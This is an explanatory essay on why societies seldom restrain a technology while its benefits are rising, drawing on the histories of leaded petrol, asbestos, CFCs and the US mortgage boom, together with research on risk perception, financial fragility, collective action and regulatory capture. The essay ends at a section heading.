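# Why societies rarely restrain a technology while its benefits are visibly accumulating

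## What the claim says and how it can be tested

Governments restrain dangerous technologies when they ban a product, cap a dose, license a plant, or make a bank hold more capital. In many well-known cases, the limit came decades after the first serious warning. One explanation for the delay is that societies rarely restrain a technology while its benefits are visibly accumulating. On this view, a limit usually comes only after a disaster, a substitute that makes the technology dispensable, or a slump that wipes out the gains people were defending.

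If the claim is true, a technology with a credible danger should be much less likely to be limited in a year when its benefits are rising than in a year when a disaster, a substitute or a slump has arrived. The test has to compare yearly rates because successful technologies spend most of their lives growing. If a product grows for forty years and declines for ten, limits imposed at random would fall in the growing years four times out of five, so a handful of limits from good years would not refute the claim. Hindsight can also make the claim look stronger than it is. Over a few decades almost every industry has an accident, a rival product and a bad year, so a historian looking backwards from a limit can nearly always find one of them close by. A trigger should count only if it was big enough that an observer could have identified it before the limit was imposed.

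Restraint here means a binding limit on making, selling or using a technology, or a voluntary limit that the technology's makers keep even though they give something up by doing so. A code of conduct that requires no sacrifice does not qualify. Visible benefits are gains that users, investors and governments can see and measure now, such as fuel savings, dividends or jobs. Forecast gains do not count, though they may well influence politicians.

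The burden of proof determines whether makers must show that a product is safe or critics must show that it is dangerous. Needleman and Gee's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* describes at length a one-day conference in Washington in 1925 where this was the central dispute. Two men there disagreed over the same thin evidence. A doctor who had treated poisoned workers wanted leaded petrol withheld until someone had shown it was not poisonous. The president of the company that made the additive thought it absurd to give up a sure saving of fuel because some laboratory animals had died.

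Under the precautionary principle, credible signs of serious harm can justify limits before the harm is proven. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), the second of two large collections of case histories, repeats the first volume's short version, which is to act to reduce potential harm "when there are reasonable grounds for concern". This is weaker than a full reversal of the burden of proof, because it lets regulators act on well-founded suspicion but does not by itself require makers to show that a product is safe before they first sell it.

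### Two kinds of danger

Leaded petrol, asbestos and banking crises are different kinds of danger, though they are often listed together as ignored warnings. Good years lead people to misjudge them in different ways.

Lead and asbestos did latent harm, meaning damage that is happening or certain to come but shows only after years. Gee and Greenberg, in *Asbestos*, put the delay between exposure and disease at 10 to 40 years and call the trap it creates the "latency lacuna". A factory cuts its dust, and doctors then find disease among the workers that dates from the older, dirtier conditions. The owners answer that today's air is far cleaner and therefore probably safe. Nobody can contradict them for another few decades, and by then the air is cleaner again and they can give the same answer. A London doctor offered a version of this reasoning to a British government inquiry in 1906, and it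 was still in use in the 1960s.

A banking crisis is a tail risk, meaning a small chance of a very large loss. An activity with such a risk usually has a good record because most years are good. Suppose an activity earns 1 unit a year but has a 2% chance each year of losing 60. On average it loses money, since 2% of 60 is 1.2. Yet the chance of twenty quiet years in a row is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, so most people who judge the activity by two decades of results will call it a success. More years of monitoring would have exposed the danger of asbestos, but they help much less with a tail risk, where the useful evidence is about how the system could fail. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article that compares forty years of such cases, counts nuclear power and civil aviation as successes but argues that few deaths do not establish that anyone has managed the risk well.

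CFCs, the chlorine compounds once common in spray cans and refrigerators, are a case of latent harm that became apparent suddenly. They thinned the ozone layer slowly and over the whole globe, and then in 1985 British scientists reported a hole over Antarctica that the models had not predicted. After European ministers had accepted a full phase-out, Joe Farman, who led the team that found the hole, wrote in *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone* that society had been hurrying too fast to notice the signs of a dead end. So a test that mixes the four cases may find a common delay with quite different causes.

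### The Collingridge dilemma

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, set out the best-known account of why control comes late. He argued that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", as quoted in Equitable Growth's *In-use and emerging technologies*, and that by the time the need is plain, changing the technology has become slow and expensive.

The argument holds even if every engineer is honest and every official diligent. In a technology's early years, they have little evidence about its effects, which show only when many people use it. Banning it on a hunch would give up gains that nobody disputes, so they sensibly wait. Meanwhile, factories, supply contracts, careers, and the layout of towns come to depend on the technology. By the time the harm becomes clear, restricting it would cause far more disruption than it would have at the start,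 and far more people would bear the losses. The UCLA article adds that the benefits of an innovation tend to be "anticipated, concrete, immediate, and privately allocable", while the harms tend to come late and unexpectedly, and to fall on everyone a little.

Collingridge had more to say about why control hardens than most people who cite him report. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, recover several of his reasons besides entrenchment:

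- Competition narrows the field, since rivals race to improve one design and stop looking at others.
- Large unit size, long lead times and specialised infrastructure make a mistake slow to discover and costly to undo.
- Experts who work for the industry shield its commitments from criticism. Collingridge called this dogmatism, and it is the only item here that involves anything like a fault.

He also described a "hedging circle" in electricity supply. Planners build extra capacity in case demand grows, consumers adjust to the plentiful power, and demand grows as forecast. Competition between states can work like competition between firms. Chesterman (2025), in *Silicon Sovereigns*, restates the dilemma for artificial intelligence and observes that governments outside the European Union have hesitated to pass new laws for fear of losing an advantage or driving innovation elsewhere.

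The dilemma fits the historical record unevenly. It suits CFCs, because nobody had identified the danger to the ozone layer until the chemicals had been on sale for some forty years. It does not suit leaded petrol, because physicians had known since antiquity that lead was poisonous, and a chemist warned the US Public Health Service about its use in petrol in 1922, before the fuel was widely used. An alcohol additive could also have done the job. Simple ignorance therefore does not explain why leaded petrol was not controlled early, when control was easy.

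The UCLA article raises a broader difficulty. It accepts that the tension between knowledge and control is real but rejects the fatalistic reading, because industrial democracies have brought many hazards under control. A new technology often carries an old hazard, such as smoke or solvents, that regulators already understand. As the article puts it: "Even disruptive innovation does not disrupt the periodic table". Advocates of control often lose the first round or two. After that, growth helps them, because more cars or factories make the damage harder to dismiss, and years of argument about feasibility tend to produce cheaper remedies. If that is right, a boom in a technology can strengthen the case for restraining it, which is nearly the reverse of the claim about visible benefits. However, the article finds that hazards with newly discovered mechanisms, such as ozone loss, have consistently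 taken longer to control and caused more conflict.

### Four cases in dates

| Case | First wide use | First credible warning | Peak use | First binding limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol | 1925 | 1922 | mid-1970s | 1924 (New York); 1972 (Germany) |
| Asbestos | 1880s–1890s | 1898 | mid-1970s (EU imports) | 1931 (UK) |
| CFCs | 1930s | 1974 | late 1980s | 1978 (US) |
| US mortgage boom | early 2000s | 2005 | 2005–06 | 2008 |

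Several of these entries depend on which restriction is counted. New York banned the sale of leaded petrol in 1924 after a run of deaths among the workers who made the additive, but the ban did not last. Germany's 1972 cap is the first national limit for which Needleman and Gee give a date, while the Oxford Lead Symposium names Japan as the first country to regulate. By then, most American petrol had long contained lead; *ETHYL* (Kovarik, 2005) puts the share at about 90% from 1930 to 1976. For CFCs, the 1978 limit is the American ban on inessential spray cans, which Earth.fm's *Back from the brink* mentions in passing. The international treaty followed in 1987.

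The last row fits the table least well, because credit booms recur and "first use" therefore means little. The row covers one boom, the growth of risky home lending in the United States. The warning is the paper that the economist Raghuram Rajan gave to central bankers at Jackson Hole in August 2005, though others had complained earlier about particular lending practices. The limit is the Federal Reserve's July 2008 rule on high-cost loans. Some states had already restricted the worst loans, and Congress passed the main reform in 2010.

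The length of a delay is a poor measure of what the claim asserts, although the half century between the warning about lead and the German cap seems to support it. The mortgage row has a gap of only three years, the shortest in the table except for the two years before New York's short-lived ban on leaded petrol, yet it fits the claim best because the rule came only after the boom had collapsed. The limits on lead, asbestos and CFCs all preceded the peak in use, in the case of asbestos by more than forty years. This seems to refute the claim, but the British asbestos rules of 1931 covered only parts of the manufacturing process, and Gee and Greenberg report two prosecutions under them between 1931 and 1968. Britain adopted a full ban in 1998. Before comparing dates, a fair test must therefore specify whether it counts all legal limits or only those that are enforced.

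### Four views and what each predicts

On one view, people who are enjoying a technology's visible benefits come to feel that its danger is small, and so they attend to it less. If so, concern should fall as the benefits grow, even without new evidence that the danger is smaller. There should be fewer hearings, fewer studies and cheaper insurance in the years when the benefits are growing.

A rival view is that the obstacle is political: those who profit from a technology block attempts to restrain it, so limits can be absent even when concern is high. If so, there should be evidence of lobbying, lawsuits and attacks on critics, and limits should come when the beneficiaries weaken or find they can profit from something else.

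Others hold that going ahead with a technology is often reasonable, because the gains are real and the warning may be wrong. If they are right, societies would impose limits sooner when the evidence of harm is stronger, regardless of who is making money.

Finally, if the claim is false, a fair sample of technologies would show that societies were about as likely to impose limits in good years as in bad ones.

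These can be true of different cases, and the first three can be true of the same case at once. Still, some facts help distinguish them. By 1918 insurers in the United States and Canada were declining to cover asbestos workers, so at least one group with its own money at stake had noticed the danger while the industry was thriving. That counts against inattention as the whole explanation, although it doesn't show that the general public had noticed. In the preface to the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), the first of the two collections, a lack of political will seemed to matter more in its histories than a lack of trusted information. This suggests a political explanation, but "lack of will" is ambiguous, because a minister who gives in to an industry and one who sincerely thinks the gains worth the risk will both do nothing, and outsiders will find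 them hard to tell apart.

The evidence on the third view also depends on the date from which the delay is counted. Britain took a hundred years to ban asbestos if the count starts with the factory inspector Lucy Deane's report of 1898, but thirty-four if it starts in 1964, when most experts accepted that asbestos caused mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen. Only the second figure is fair evidence against the claim that societies act once they know, and even that figure does not account for what doctors had established about other asbestos diseases by 1930.

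### The selection problem

Most of the evidence for the claim comes from cases that are famous because they went wrong. Suppose people issued credible warnings about a hundred technologies, and governments dealt with eighty of them in time. A book that took its fourteen chapters from the other twenty would show late action every time, even if every chapter were accurate.

A similar problem affects the two European collections. In the 2013 volume, the European Environment Agency acknowledges that most of its cases are "false negatives", in which warnings existed but nobody took preventive action. The editors chose the topics with advice from an advisory board, the agency's scientific committee and an academy of occupational and environmental health specialists, and many of the authors had been involved in the controversies they describe. Herbert Needleman, who co-wrote the chapter on lead,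 did some of the central research on lead and children's intelligence, and the industry attacked him for it. He is an excellent witness to what happened, but his account can't show that leaded petrol is a typical technology.

The agency did try to correct for this. The 2013 volume opens its case studies with an analysis of false positives, cases where governments acted on a warning that later turned out to be unfounded, and finds that they are few. This answers a complaint about needless regulation, but it does not supply the comparison group the claim most needs. That group is the true positives, real dangers that governments limited in time, while the technology was still bringing benefits. Such cases are hard to find because a limit that works prevents the disaster, and few people write histories of disasters that did not happen. It is also impossible to be certain afterwards that the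 danger was real.

Collections of successes have the opposite bias. The UCLA article uses cases chosen to illustrate types of good and bad management, and it concedes that some of the good outcomes, especially in research where experts feared a catastrophe, might have been luck. Researchers could build a better sample by first using documents from a given period to list the technologies about which competent people raised a serious alarm at the time. Only then would they look up whether a limit followed, whether anyone enforced it, and whether sales were rising when it came.

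## The view that visible benefits dull attention to danger

Visible benefits could dull attention to danger in several ways. People may judge how dangerous something is partly by how much they like it, or they may come to expect no harm after years without any. In finance, lenders and investors may take on more risk because their earlier risks paid off. Psychologists have tested the first two ideas in experiments. The work on finance is mostly theory, but it gives the fullest account of how good times could increase a danger as well as hide it.

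### Liking a technology and judging its risk

Among technologies in use, high risk probably goes with high benefit, because few societies would tolerate something both dangerous and useless. Yet people tend to think that the more useful a technology is, the less risky it is. They tend to rate X-rays and vaccines as very useful and fairly safe, and food additives as risky and not very useful. *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) explains this by the affect heuristic, in which people judge both the risk and the benefit of a thing from one overall feeling about it.

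They reasoned that people in a hurry would rely more on feeling. So they had 54 psychology students in Western Australia rate the risks and benefits to Australian society of 23 items, from bicycles to nuclear power plants. About half the students had 5.2 seconds for each rating, and the rest had no time limit. For each item, the researchers checked whether students who saw more benefit also saw less risk. A correlation of −1 would mean that the two ratings were perfectly opposed, and 0 that they had no linear relation. The mean correlation across the items was −0.37 for the hurried students and −0.12 for the others. The gap was widest for alcoholic drinks, at −0.71 for the hurried students and 0.07 for the others.

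A figure of −0.12 is close to zero, which suggests that the link mostly disappears when people have time to think. But when the researchers compared items within each student's own ratings, the unhurried students still averaged −0.33, against −0.45 for the hurried ones, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. Neither comparison shows whether seeing a benefit makes a danger look smaller, which a claim about good times depends on.

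A second experiment came closer. Finucane and colleagues gave American students short texts about nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. Each text described either the benefits or the risks as high or low, and didn't mention the other. The researchers then checked whether the students' ratings of the unmentioned quality changed. On the whole these ratings moved as predicted, but the individual results were mixed. The texts shifted the rating they were aimed at in only half of the trials. Within that half, the other rating moved in the predicted direction 45% of the time and in the opposite direction 23% of the time.

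Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated this second experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. Their average results, on a scale from 1 to 10, were as follows.

| What the text described | Rating it left out | Average change in that rating |
|---|---|---|
| High benefit | Risk | −0.62 |
| Low benefit | Risk | −0.14 |
| High risk | Benefit | −1.01 |
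| Low risk | Benefit | +0.74 |

The top row is the most relevant here, because people in a boom keep hearing about high benefits. Reading about benefits, with no new information about danger, lowered people's risk ratings by a modest 0.62 points. Someone who had rated the risk of nuclear power at 7 would now rate it a little above 6.

The affect heuristic predicts that people who read that a technology has little benefit will like it less and so see more danger in it, but the second row does not show this. This complicates the idea that a slump makes it easier to limit a technology. If people see no more danger in a technology when its benefits look small, a slump would have to make limits easier in some other way, perhaps by leaving fewer people with an interest in defending the technology.

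Efendic and colleagues stress that their replication also does not show that feeling connects the two ratings, since they had no direct evidence that a change in feeling came in between. People may simply hear "risky" as "bad" and "beneficial" as "good". Or they may reason that a technology with large benefits has probably passed some safety checks. The link was slightly stronger among people in a pleasant mood, which would fit a theory of booms well. But few participants were in a bad mood, and earlier researchers found that putting people in a bad mood strengthened the link too.

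Skagerlund, Forsblad and colleagues (2020), in *The Affect Heuristic and Risk Perception*, had one group of young Swedes rate only the risks of 64 activities and another group only the benefits. The correlation between the two groups' averages was −0.86, against −0.85 for a group that rated both. This makes it less likely that the negative correlation arises just because people who rate both keep their two answers consistent. However, the list ranged from reading a book to taking ecstasy, so some of the correlation may reflect the activities themselves.

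Good news about a technology's benefits would lower concern about its dangers whether people judge danger by feeling or by inference, so the difference may not matter much for the timing of restraint. It matters a great deal for whether people are making a mistake, because wide use without visible harm can be real evidence of safety.

### What people learn from quiet years

People who learn about a rare danger only from their own experience can also underrate it, even if they don't like the technology. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) gave 100 students at the Technion in Haifa choices between pairs of gambles. In one pair, the students could lose 3 points for certain or take a 10% chance of losing 32. Half the students read the odds. The other half could sample each gamble by clicking a button as often as they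 liked, before making a single choice for real money.

The gamble is slightly worse, since its average loss is 3.2. Among the students who read the odds, 36% took it, compared with 72% of those who learned by clicking. Many decisions about restraint involve a similar choice, where a limit brings a definite loss now and going without one carries a small chance of a large loss.

Most of the difference seems to come from small samples. The typical student clicked about 15 times, roughly seven per button, and 78% of the students saw the rare outcome less often than its true odds implied. In the choice between losing 3 and risking a loss of 32, twelve of those who clicked had seen the big loss less often than its odds implied, and all twelve took the gamble. Six of the other thirteen did. These groups are tiny, but the pattern recurs in the other problems where it could be checked.

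Suppose a disaster has a 1% chance of happening in each trial. A person who watches 50 trials has about a 60% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of never seeing it. If 100 people each watch their own 50 trials, about 60 will never see the disaster, 31 will see it once, and 9 will see it more often. Someone who saw it once would estimate the risk at 2%, twice its true value. The average of all their experiences is correct, but most of them, enough to win a vote, have learned that the disaster does not happen.

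The problem is worse with banking crises because everyone in a country lives through the same events, so there is no unlucky minority to warn the rest. After 50 years without a crisis, almost nobody of working age remembers one.

Later experiments support the general finding, with some limits. In *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018) pooled 80 datasets with more than 45,000 choices from experience. Where they could compare these with choices from written odds, the two differed by an average of 9.7 percentage points, in the direction expected if people choosing from experience underweight rare events. Small samples were the largest cause. In 36% of trials, at least one possible outcome never appeared in what people saw. Some of the gap remained even when experimenters ensured that what people saw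 matched the true odds.

The gap was about 20 points when one of the options was safe, but on the same measure it almost vanished when both were risky. Wulff and colleagues suggest that when both are risky, people learning from experience may miss rare events in both options, so the errors cancel. If so, years without an accident should favour a dangerous technology most when the alternative has a known cost, such as more expensive fuel, and less when holding back has rare dangers of its own.

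Experience also affects how people receive a warning. Hertwig and colleagues give the example of a parent who reads that about one vaccinated child in 14,000 will have a seizure, and a doctor who knows the same figure but has also vaccinated many children without seeing a seizure. They may disagree about the vaccine even though they agree on the facts. The doctor is probably the better judge in this case. People who work every day with a technology whose failures are rare and catastrophic have the same kind of experience as the doctor, but their confidence is worth much less.

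The experiments fit tail risk better than latent harm, because every click produced its result at once, whereas asbestos disease took decades to appear. More clicks would correct the students' error, but more experience would not have helped an asbestos factory owner in the first ten years. This suggests that latent harm is even harder to learn about from experience, though the experiments did not test that.

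### Why calm makes finance fragile

Hyman Minsky, an American economist, argued that a long calm in finance makes the odds worse, whereas in the laboratory the odds stay the same however often people press the button. *The Financial Instability Hypothesis* (Minsky, 1992) sorted borrowers into three kinds by how they meet their debts.

Suppose a property company owes 100, pays 5% interest, and must repay 10 of the loan this year. If its rents bring in 20, it can pay both the interest and the repayment, and Minsky would class it as a hedge borrower. If they bring in 7, it can pay the interest but must borrow again to make the repayment, which he called speculative finance. If they bring in only 3, it must borrow more or sell something just to pay the interest, which is Ponzi finance. If the interest rate then rises to 8%, the company with 20 can still make both payments, but the company with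 7 can no longer cover its interest and becomes a Ponzi borrower, even though its buildings and tenants haven't changed.

An economy made up mostly of hedge borrowers can absorb a shock like that. When many borrowers are speculative or Ponzi, they have to sell assets to raise cash, and if enough sell at once, asset values collapse. Minsky's central proposition was that over a long period of prosperity, economies move from mostly hedge borrowing towards more speculative and Ponzi borrowing, which makes them more fragile.

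One reason, as summarised by AIER, an American economics institute, is that decision-makers grow more optimistic the longer good times last, and so accept more risk and more debt. Minsky's own text gives a less familiar reason, based on his view of profits. In the simplest version of his model, the total profits of all firms equal their total investment. So while firms keep borrowing to invest, their spending becomes other firms' profits, and those firms can repay what they borrowed earlier. Doubtful loans turn out well because the lending has continued. A banker who checks the records finds few defaults. The records are accurate, but defaults are low partly because of the boom itself.

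This claim is stronger than the claim that people draw too few samples, because even a careful observer with complete data could go wrong, but it is weaker as evidence about attention. Minsky described bankers as "merchants of debt" who profit by inventing new things to lend against. A banker could understand the danger and still lend, since the fees come now and somebody else may bear the losses. The 1992 paper also states the drift towards fragility as a theorem without testing it.

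John Kenneth Galbraith blamed forgetting more directly. His 1990 book on speculative booms describes "the extreme brevity of the financial memory", as quoted in *Financial crisis* (2012), and according to Fisher Investments he put the limit of that memory at about 20 years. An essay on the book from IDEAs, a network of economists, adds that in each boom people treat some new financial instrument as having reduced or eliminated the risk. That gives them a reason to disregard the history they do remember.

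Galbraith's evidence was a series of famous manias, so it has the same selection problem as the European collections of ignored warnings. A history of euphoria would leave out any market where investors remembered the last crash and stayed cautious. The experiments also support him only partly. Hertwig and colleagues found that the later half of what people had seen predicted 75% of their choices, and the earlier half only 59%. But Wulff and colleagues found this greater influence of recent events only where people could choose when to stop looking, and they attributed it to how people stop rather than to fading memory.

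### A model of neglected risk

A neglected risk is a danger that people don't consider at all, rather than one they knowingly accept. *Neglected Risks* (Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny, 2015) presents an economic model of how good news could produce one. Investors in the model pay too much attention to whichever outcome recent news has made more likely, and too little to the others.

Suppose investors think a mortgage bond has a 30% chance of making a loss, and give this view the weight of a single piece of news. After two good reports, someone who updated correctly would put the chance of loss at 10%, which is 0.3 divided by 3. The investors in the model notice that the good outcome has become more likely, and shrink the odds of the bad one further. If they shrink those odds to a fifth of the correct value, they put the chance of loss at about 2%. An investor with a rule against bonds that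 have more than a 5% chance of loss should refuse this one, but buys it. The issuers see the demand and sell more debt.

The investors underreact to bad news at first and then overreact. In the extreme version of the model, they completely ignore the outcome that fits the news less well, so after the two good reports they see no chance of loss. If the next batch of news contains one bad report and ten good ones, they dismiss the bad report as a fluke. If it contains one bad report and eight good ones, they become certain of a loss, even though the correct probability is only slightly higher, at about 11% rather than 9%. Gennaioli and colleagues think this may explain why American investors shrugged off the collapse of the investment bank Bear Stearns in early 2008 but panicked when Lehman Brothers failed that September.

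In this model, people stop thinking about a danger because it doesn't resemble the recent news, even though the danger may be quite likely, with a 10% chance of loss, for example. This makes the theory more relevant to ordinary technologies than a theory about one-in-a-thousand events would be.

The same economists had earlier shown how neglecting a risk can enlarge a loss, using a model in which people think only of the most likely outcomes. The investors in *Neglected Risks, Financial Innovation, and Financial Fragility* (Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny, 2012) want something completely safe. Suppose a bank owns loans that will pay 120 if the economy grows, 80 in a mild downturn and 50 in a recession. If investors keep the recession in mind, the bank can sell promises to repay only 50 as safe. If they think only of growth and a mild downturn, it can sell promises to repay 80, and the extra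 30 exists only because they overlooked the recession. When bad news reminds them of it, they realise that a recession would return only 50 of every 80 they were promised, and they rush to sell even though a recession is still unlikely.

These conclusions all follow from assumptions about how investors think. Checking whether real investors behave this way requires evidence from the prices and forecasts of actual booms.

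### From students and investors to legislatures

A student rating natural gas on a ten-point scale faces a very different task from a parliament deciding whether to ban something. Legislators have months, staff and political opponents. They also mostly learn about dangers from written reports, and in the button experiment, people who read the odds gave rare events more weight than people who learned from experience. Taken literally, that result might imply that parliaments would be too cautious. Skagerlund and colleagues also found that the strength of the link between judged risk and benefit varied with people's scores on a test of cognitive reflection, the ability to catch and override a wrong first answer. An average taken from students or online volunteers may therefore not hold for a committee of specialists.

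But time and expertise do not seem to give complete protection. The participants in the 2022 replication had no time limit, and reading about benefits still lowered their estimates of risk. The rating agencies that graded American mortgage securities before 2008 had mathematical models and professional staff, yet Gennaioli and colleagues report that the models largely did not account for how sensitive the top-rated securities were to house prices. The agencies are weaker evidence, because Rajan, who gave his 2005 warning from inside the profession, put more of the blame on bankers' incentives, and either bad incentives or dulled attention would be expected to produce a model that leaves out an inconvenient possibility.

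Deliberation also comes late, because a parliament examines only the dangers that ministers, journalists and voters raise, and these people have mostly seen the technology work. If quiet years dull their attention, that could plausibly happen well before anyone writes a report, but none of the experiments or models here tests this.

The insurers who were turning away asbestos workers by 1918 provide the closest thing to a direct test of this view in the cases so far. Their caution fits the work on experience fairly well. A factory manager might know a few hundred workers, many of them recently hired, while an insurer can compare the deaths of thousands over many years and loses money if it guesses wrong. On this account, inattention should be worse among people with short, local and pleasant experience of a technology than among those who pool long records. But if some people with good records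 saw the danger while the industry was growing, inattention cannot explain why their knowledge led to no limit.

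## The view that those who profit block restraint

Other people were making money from asbestos, which may explain why the insurers' knowledge of it led to no limits on its use. On this view, those who gain from a technology can block restraint without winning over the public, as long as they care more than anyone else about one decision and can act on it together.

### Why five firms can outweigh ten million people

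The American economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that people who share an interest often fail to act on it. In *collective action* (Olson, 2008), a dictionary entry that restates the argument, he explains that anyone who helps win a benefit for a group bears the full cost of helping but shares the benefit with the whole group, including those who did nothing. In a group of two equal firms, each gets half of what its lobbying wins. In a group of ten, each gets a tenth, and in a group of a million people, each gets a millionth.

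Suppose five firms each earn $20 million a year from a dangerous product, which costs ten million people $15 each a year in illness and damage. The firms gain $100 million and the public loses $150 million, so a ban would leave society better off. Now suppose $4 million buys a campaign with an even chance of deciding the matter. Any one firm would gain by paying for it alone, since an even chance of keeping $20 million is worth $10 million on average. A campaign of the same size for the public would cost 40 cents a head. But one person's 40 cents makes no noticeable difference, and someone who keeps the money benefits just as much if the campaign succeeds. Most people therefore keep it, and the campaign never starts.

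Large groups can overcome this problem if they offer something that only contributors get, as professional associations do with journals and insurance. Olson thought few groups managed it, and observed that most consumers in every major country belong to no organisation that works mainly for consumers. *Goodbye to Pluralism* (Pierson, 2015) cites a calculation that American companies and trade associations outspent unions, environmental groups and other such bodies on lobbying by 22 to 1 in 1998, and later by 34 to 1.

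Dangerous technologies make the imbalance worse. In the preface to its 2001 volume, the European Environment Agency describes the costs of prevention as "tangible, clearly allocated and often short term", while the costs of doing nothing are vaguer, more widely spread and usually later. A factory owner can work out what a ban would cost next year, but the people who will fall ill in thirty years don't know it yet, and some of them are not yet born.

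If a boom doubles sales, each firm in the example has $40 million a year to defend and more cash to defend it with. The harm may double too, but if it is latent, nobody will see the increase for decades. But Olson thought that even groups that can organise usually take a long time to do so, which would make a young industry politically weaker than its profits suggest. A boom may also bring in hundreds of new firms, each with less to gain from a political victory. That matters less if one firm is big enough to pay for the lobbying alone, since the small firms then benefit for free.

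### Governments that need the industry

An industry may not need to lobby much if ministers already depend on it. Yale political scientist Charles Lindblom pointed out that governments in market economies cannot order firms to invest or hire, only induce them to, and that unemployment or stagnation can bring a government down. So an official who defers to business "does not have to be bribed, duped, or pressured to do so", as Lindblom wrote in a 1977 book that Blokland quotes in *Politics is no Match for Business*. Farrelly (2007), in *Lindblom on The Market As Prison*, summarises a later article in which Lindblom described the punishment for policies that hurt business as automatic. If a government imposed the strictest possible environmental rules overnight, people would lose their jobs even if no employer intended to punish the government.

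Blokland's own example is the car factory that Tesla opened in Brandenburg, one of Germany's less prosperous states, with a promise of 12,000 initial jobs. Other states had wanted the factory, and Brandenburg's dependence on the investor made it eager to help. Tesla built on provisional permits while environmental checks and residents' appeals continued, and the state's economy minister posted admiring photographs of the site. But these legal checks and appeals still delayed production, which Tesla had planned to start in July 2021, and the factory opened only in March 2022.

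As a sector grows, it employs more people and pays more tax, so a government that restrains it has more to lose. A boom across the whole economy could make restraint easier, because a government with full employment can accept losing some jobs, while one in a recession may fear losing any. If Lindblom is right, governments should be least willing to restrain a technology when it is booming and most of the economy is not. A slump in the industry should make limits easier to impose, unless ministers decide to rescue it.

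### Regulators and the industries they regulate

Even after a legislature has created a regulator, the industry may end up controlling it. Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. Economists now call this capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese, in a chapter on Stigler's article, point out that it never uses the phrase "regulatory capture". Stigler reasoned that political parties need votes and money, and industries can supply both. A voter who loses a little from each of a hundred policies has no good reason to study any of them.

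Stigler thought that industries mostly want the state to keep out competitors. He noted that by 1971 the American aviation authority had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938. His theory suggests that an agency regulating a dangerous technology would make it hard for new firms to enter the market but would not restrict established firms' sales.

Stigler tested the theory on lorries. By the early 1930s every American state limited their size and weight, as they were quickly taking freight from the railways. Stigler expected looser limits in states where many farmers owned lorries, where the roads were good, and where railway journeys were long, since lorries competed less over long distances. He found this pattern. The three factors accounted for about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheeled lorries, and about a quarter for six-wheeled ones.

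This result fits poorly with the claim about visible benefits, because the states restrained a useful technology while it was growing fast. It fits better with the political view, on which a booming technology can meet early limits if it threatens another organised industry. The result for good roads can also be explained without industry influence, since heavy lorries damage weak roads.

A boom probably makes capture easier because a growing industry has more good jobs to offer. According to Pierson, about half of US Congress members go on to become lobbyists, compared with 3% in 1974. An official who hopes for such a job has a reason to accommodate the industry well before receiving an offer.

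### Buying time with doubt

When critics carry the burden of proof, an industry only has to keep the question open. A tobacco executive wrote in a 1969 memo that "Doubt is our product" (Oreskes and Conway 2011, quoted in NYU's summary of the book). Their book, *Merchants of Doubt*, describes how a small group of scientists with industrial and political connections disputed the evidence on smoking, then on acid rain and the ozone hole.

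Those who profit from a technology rarely need to deny its harms outright. Project Syndicate's *Manufacturing Scientific Uncertainty* describes "product defense" consultants who look for flaws in every unwelcome study. They often accept that a link with disease may exist but insist that the evidence is inconclusive. People then argue about the science instead of what to do. David Michaels, who has written most about the practice, became responsible for safety across America's nuclear weapons complex in 1998. He recalls in *Doubt Is Their Product* (2005) that the exposure limit for beryllium, a toxic metal, was still the one from 1949. *Silicosis history* traces the method back at least to 1930, when a conference in Johannesburg, influenced by industry doctors, narrowed the definition of the lung disease for which miners could claim compensation.

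Creating doubt about a product's harms costs a firm little compared with the earnings it stands to lose. A firm that earns $200 million a year from a product can spend $5 million on sympathetic research and come out ahead if this delays a ban by ten days. If a boom doubles its earnings, a five-day delay is enough.

An industry's attacks on research can look like honest scientific disagreement to outsiders, and some of the studies it attacks are flawed. The evidence against tobacco companies is unusually strong because lawsuits and whistleblowers exposed their internal papers. According to *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community*, these papers showed that the companies knew smoking was dangerous while they funded research concluding that it did not cause cancer. The makers of leaded petrol and asbestos were also heavily involved in the research on their products.

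### Sunk investment

A firm that has already spent money on a factory has another reason to fight a ban. Suppose a factory costs 100 to build, will bring in 110 over its life, and has no other use. If the government bans the product before construction starts, the owner loses the 10 of profit and can put the 100 into something else. If the ban comes the day after the factory opens, the owner loses the whole 110, eleven times as much.

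Collingridge's account of entrenchment was mainly about the cost of change to society. Sunk investment also affects who resists, because a firm that once had only a mild preference will fight when its capital is at stake. Workers who have spent years learning a trade are in a similar position.

In a boom, firms build new plants faster than their old ones wear out, so what they would lose from a ban rises each year. That potential loss starts to fall once building slows. The owner of a plant near the end of its life has little income left to protect, so a government that waits until then, but acts before the plant is replaced, should meet much less resistance. Some limits that seem to follow a slump may have followed the ageing of equipment instead.

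### Rivalry

Firms may also carry on with something they would all prefer to stop. Suppose two banks can each earn 10 a year from a risky kind of lending, and each bank's lending creates risks that cost each of them an average of 6 a year. If both lend, each earns 10 and loses 12, which leaves it 2 worse off than if neither had lent. But each bank still does better by lending, whatever the other does. If the other lends, a bank that stops loses 6 instead of 2, and if the other stops, a bank that keeps lending gains 4 instead of nothing.

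These banks have a reason to want a rule that binds them both, but a boom can remove that reason. If the lending starts to earn 13 instead of 10, each bank makes a profit of 1 even when both lend, so neither has much interest in a joint limit. A bank that doesn't lend while the market is growing may also permanently lose customers.

States face a similar problem. Stigler argued that regulating only one part of a market is impossible. If the junior executives of one state organised to push up their pay, employers would recruit in another. In his sample, states did not license occupations with national markets, such as engineers and accountants, or licensed them only in part, whereas they fully licensed doctors and lawyers. Similarly, a state that bans a product may lose the factories and still suffer some of the harm if its neighbours keep making it. The German states that wanted Tesla's factory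 were competing in this way, and each had reason to worry that another would demand less of the company.

### When industries ask for rules, or lose

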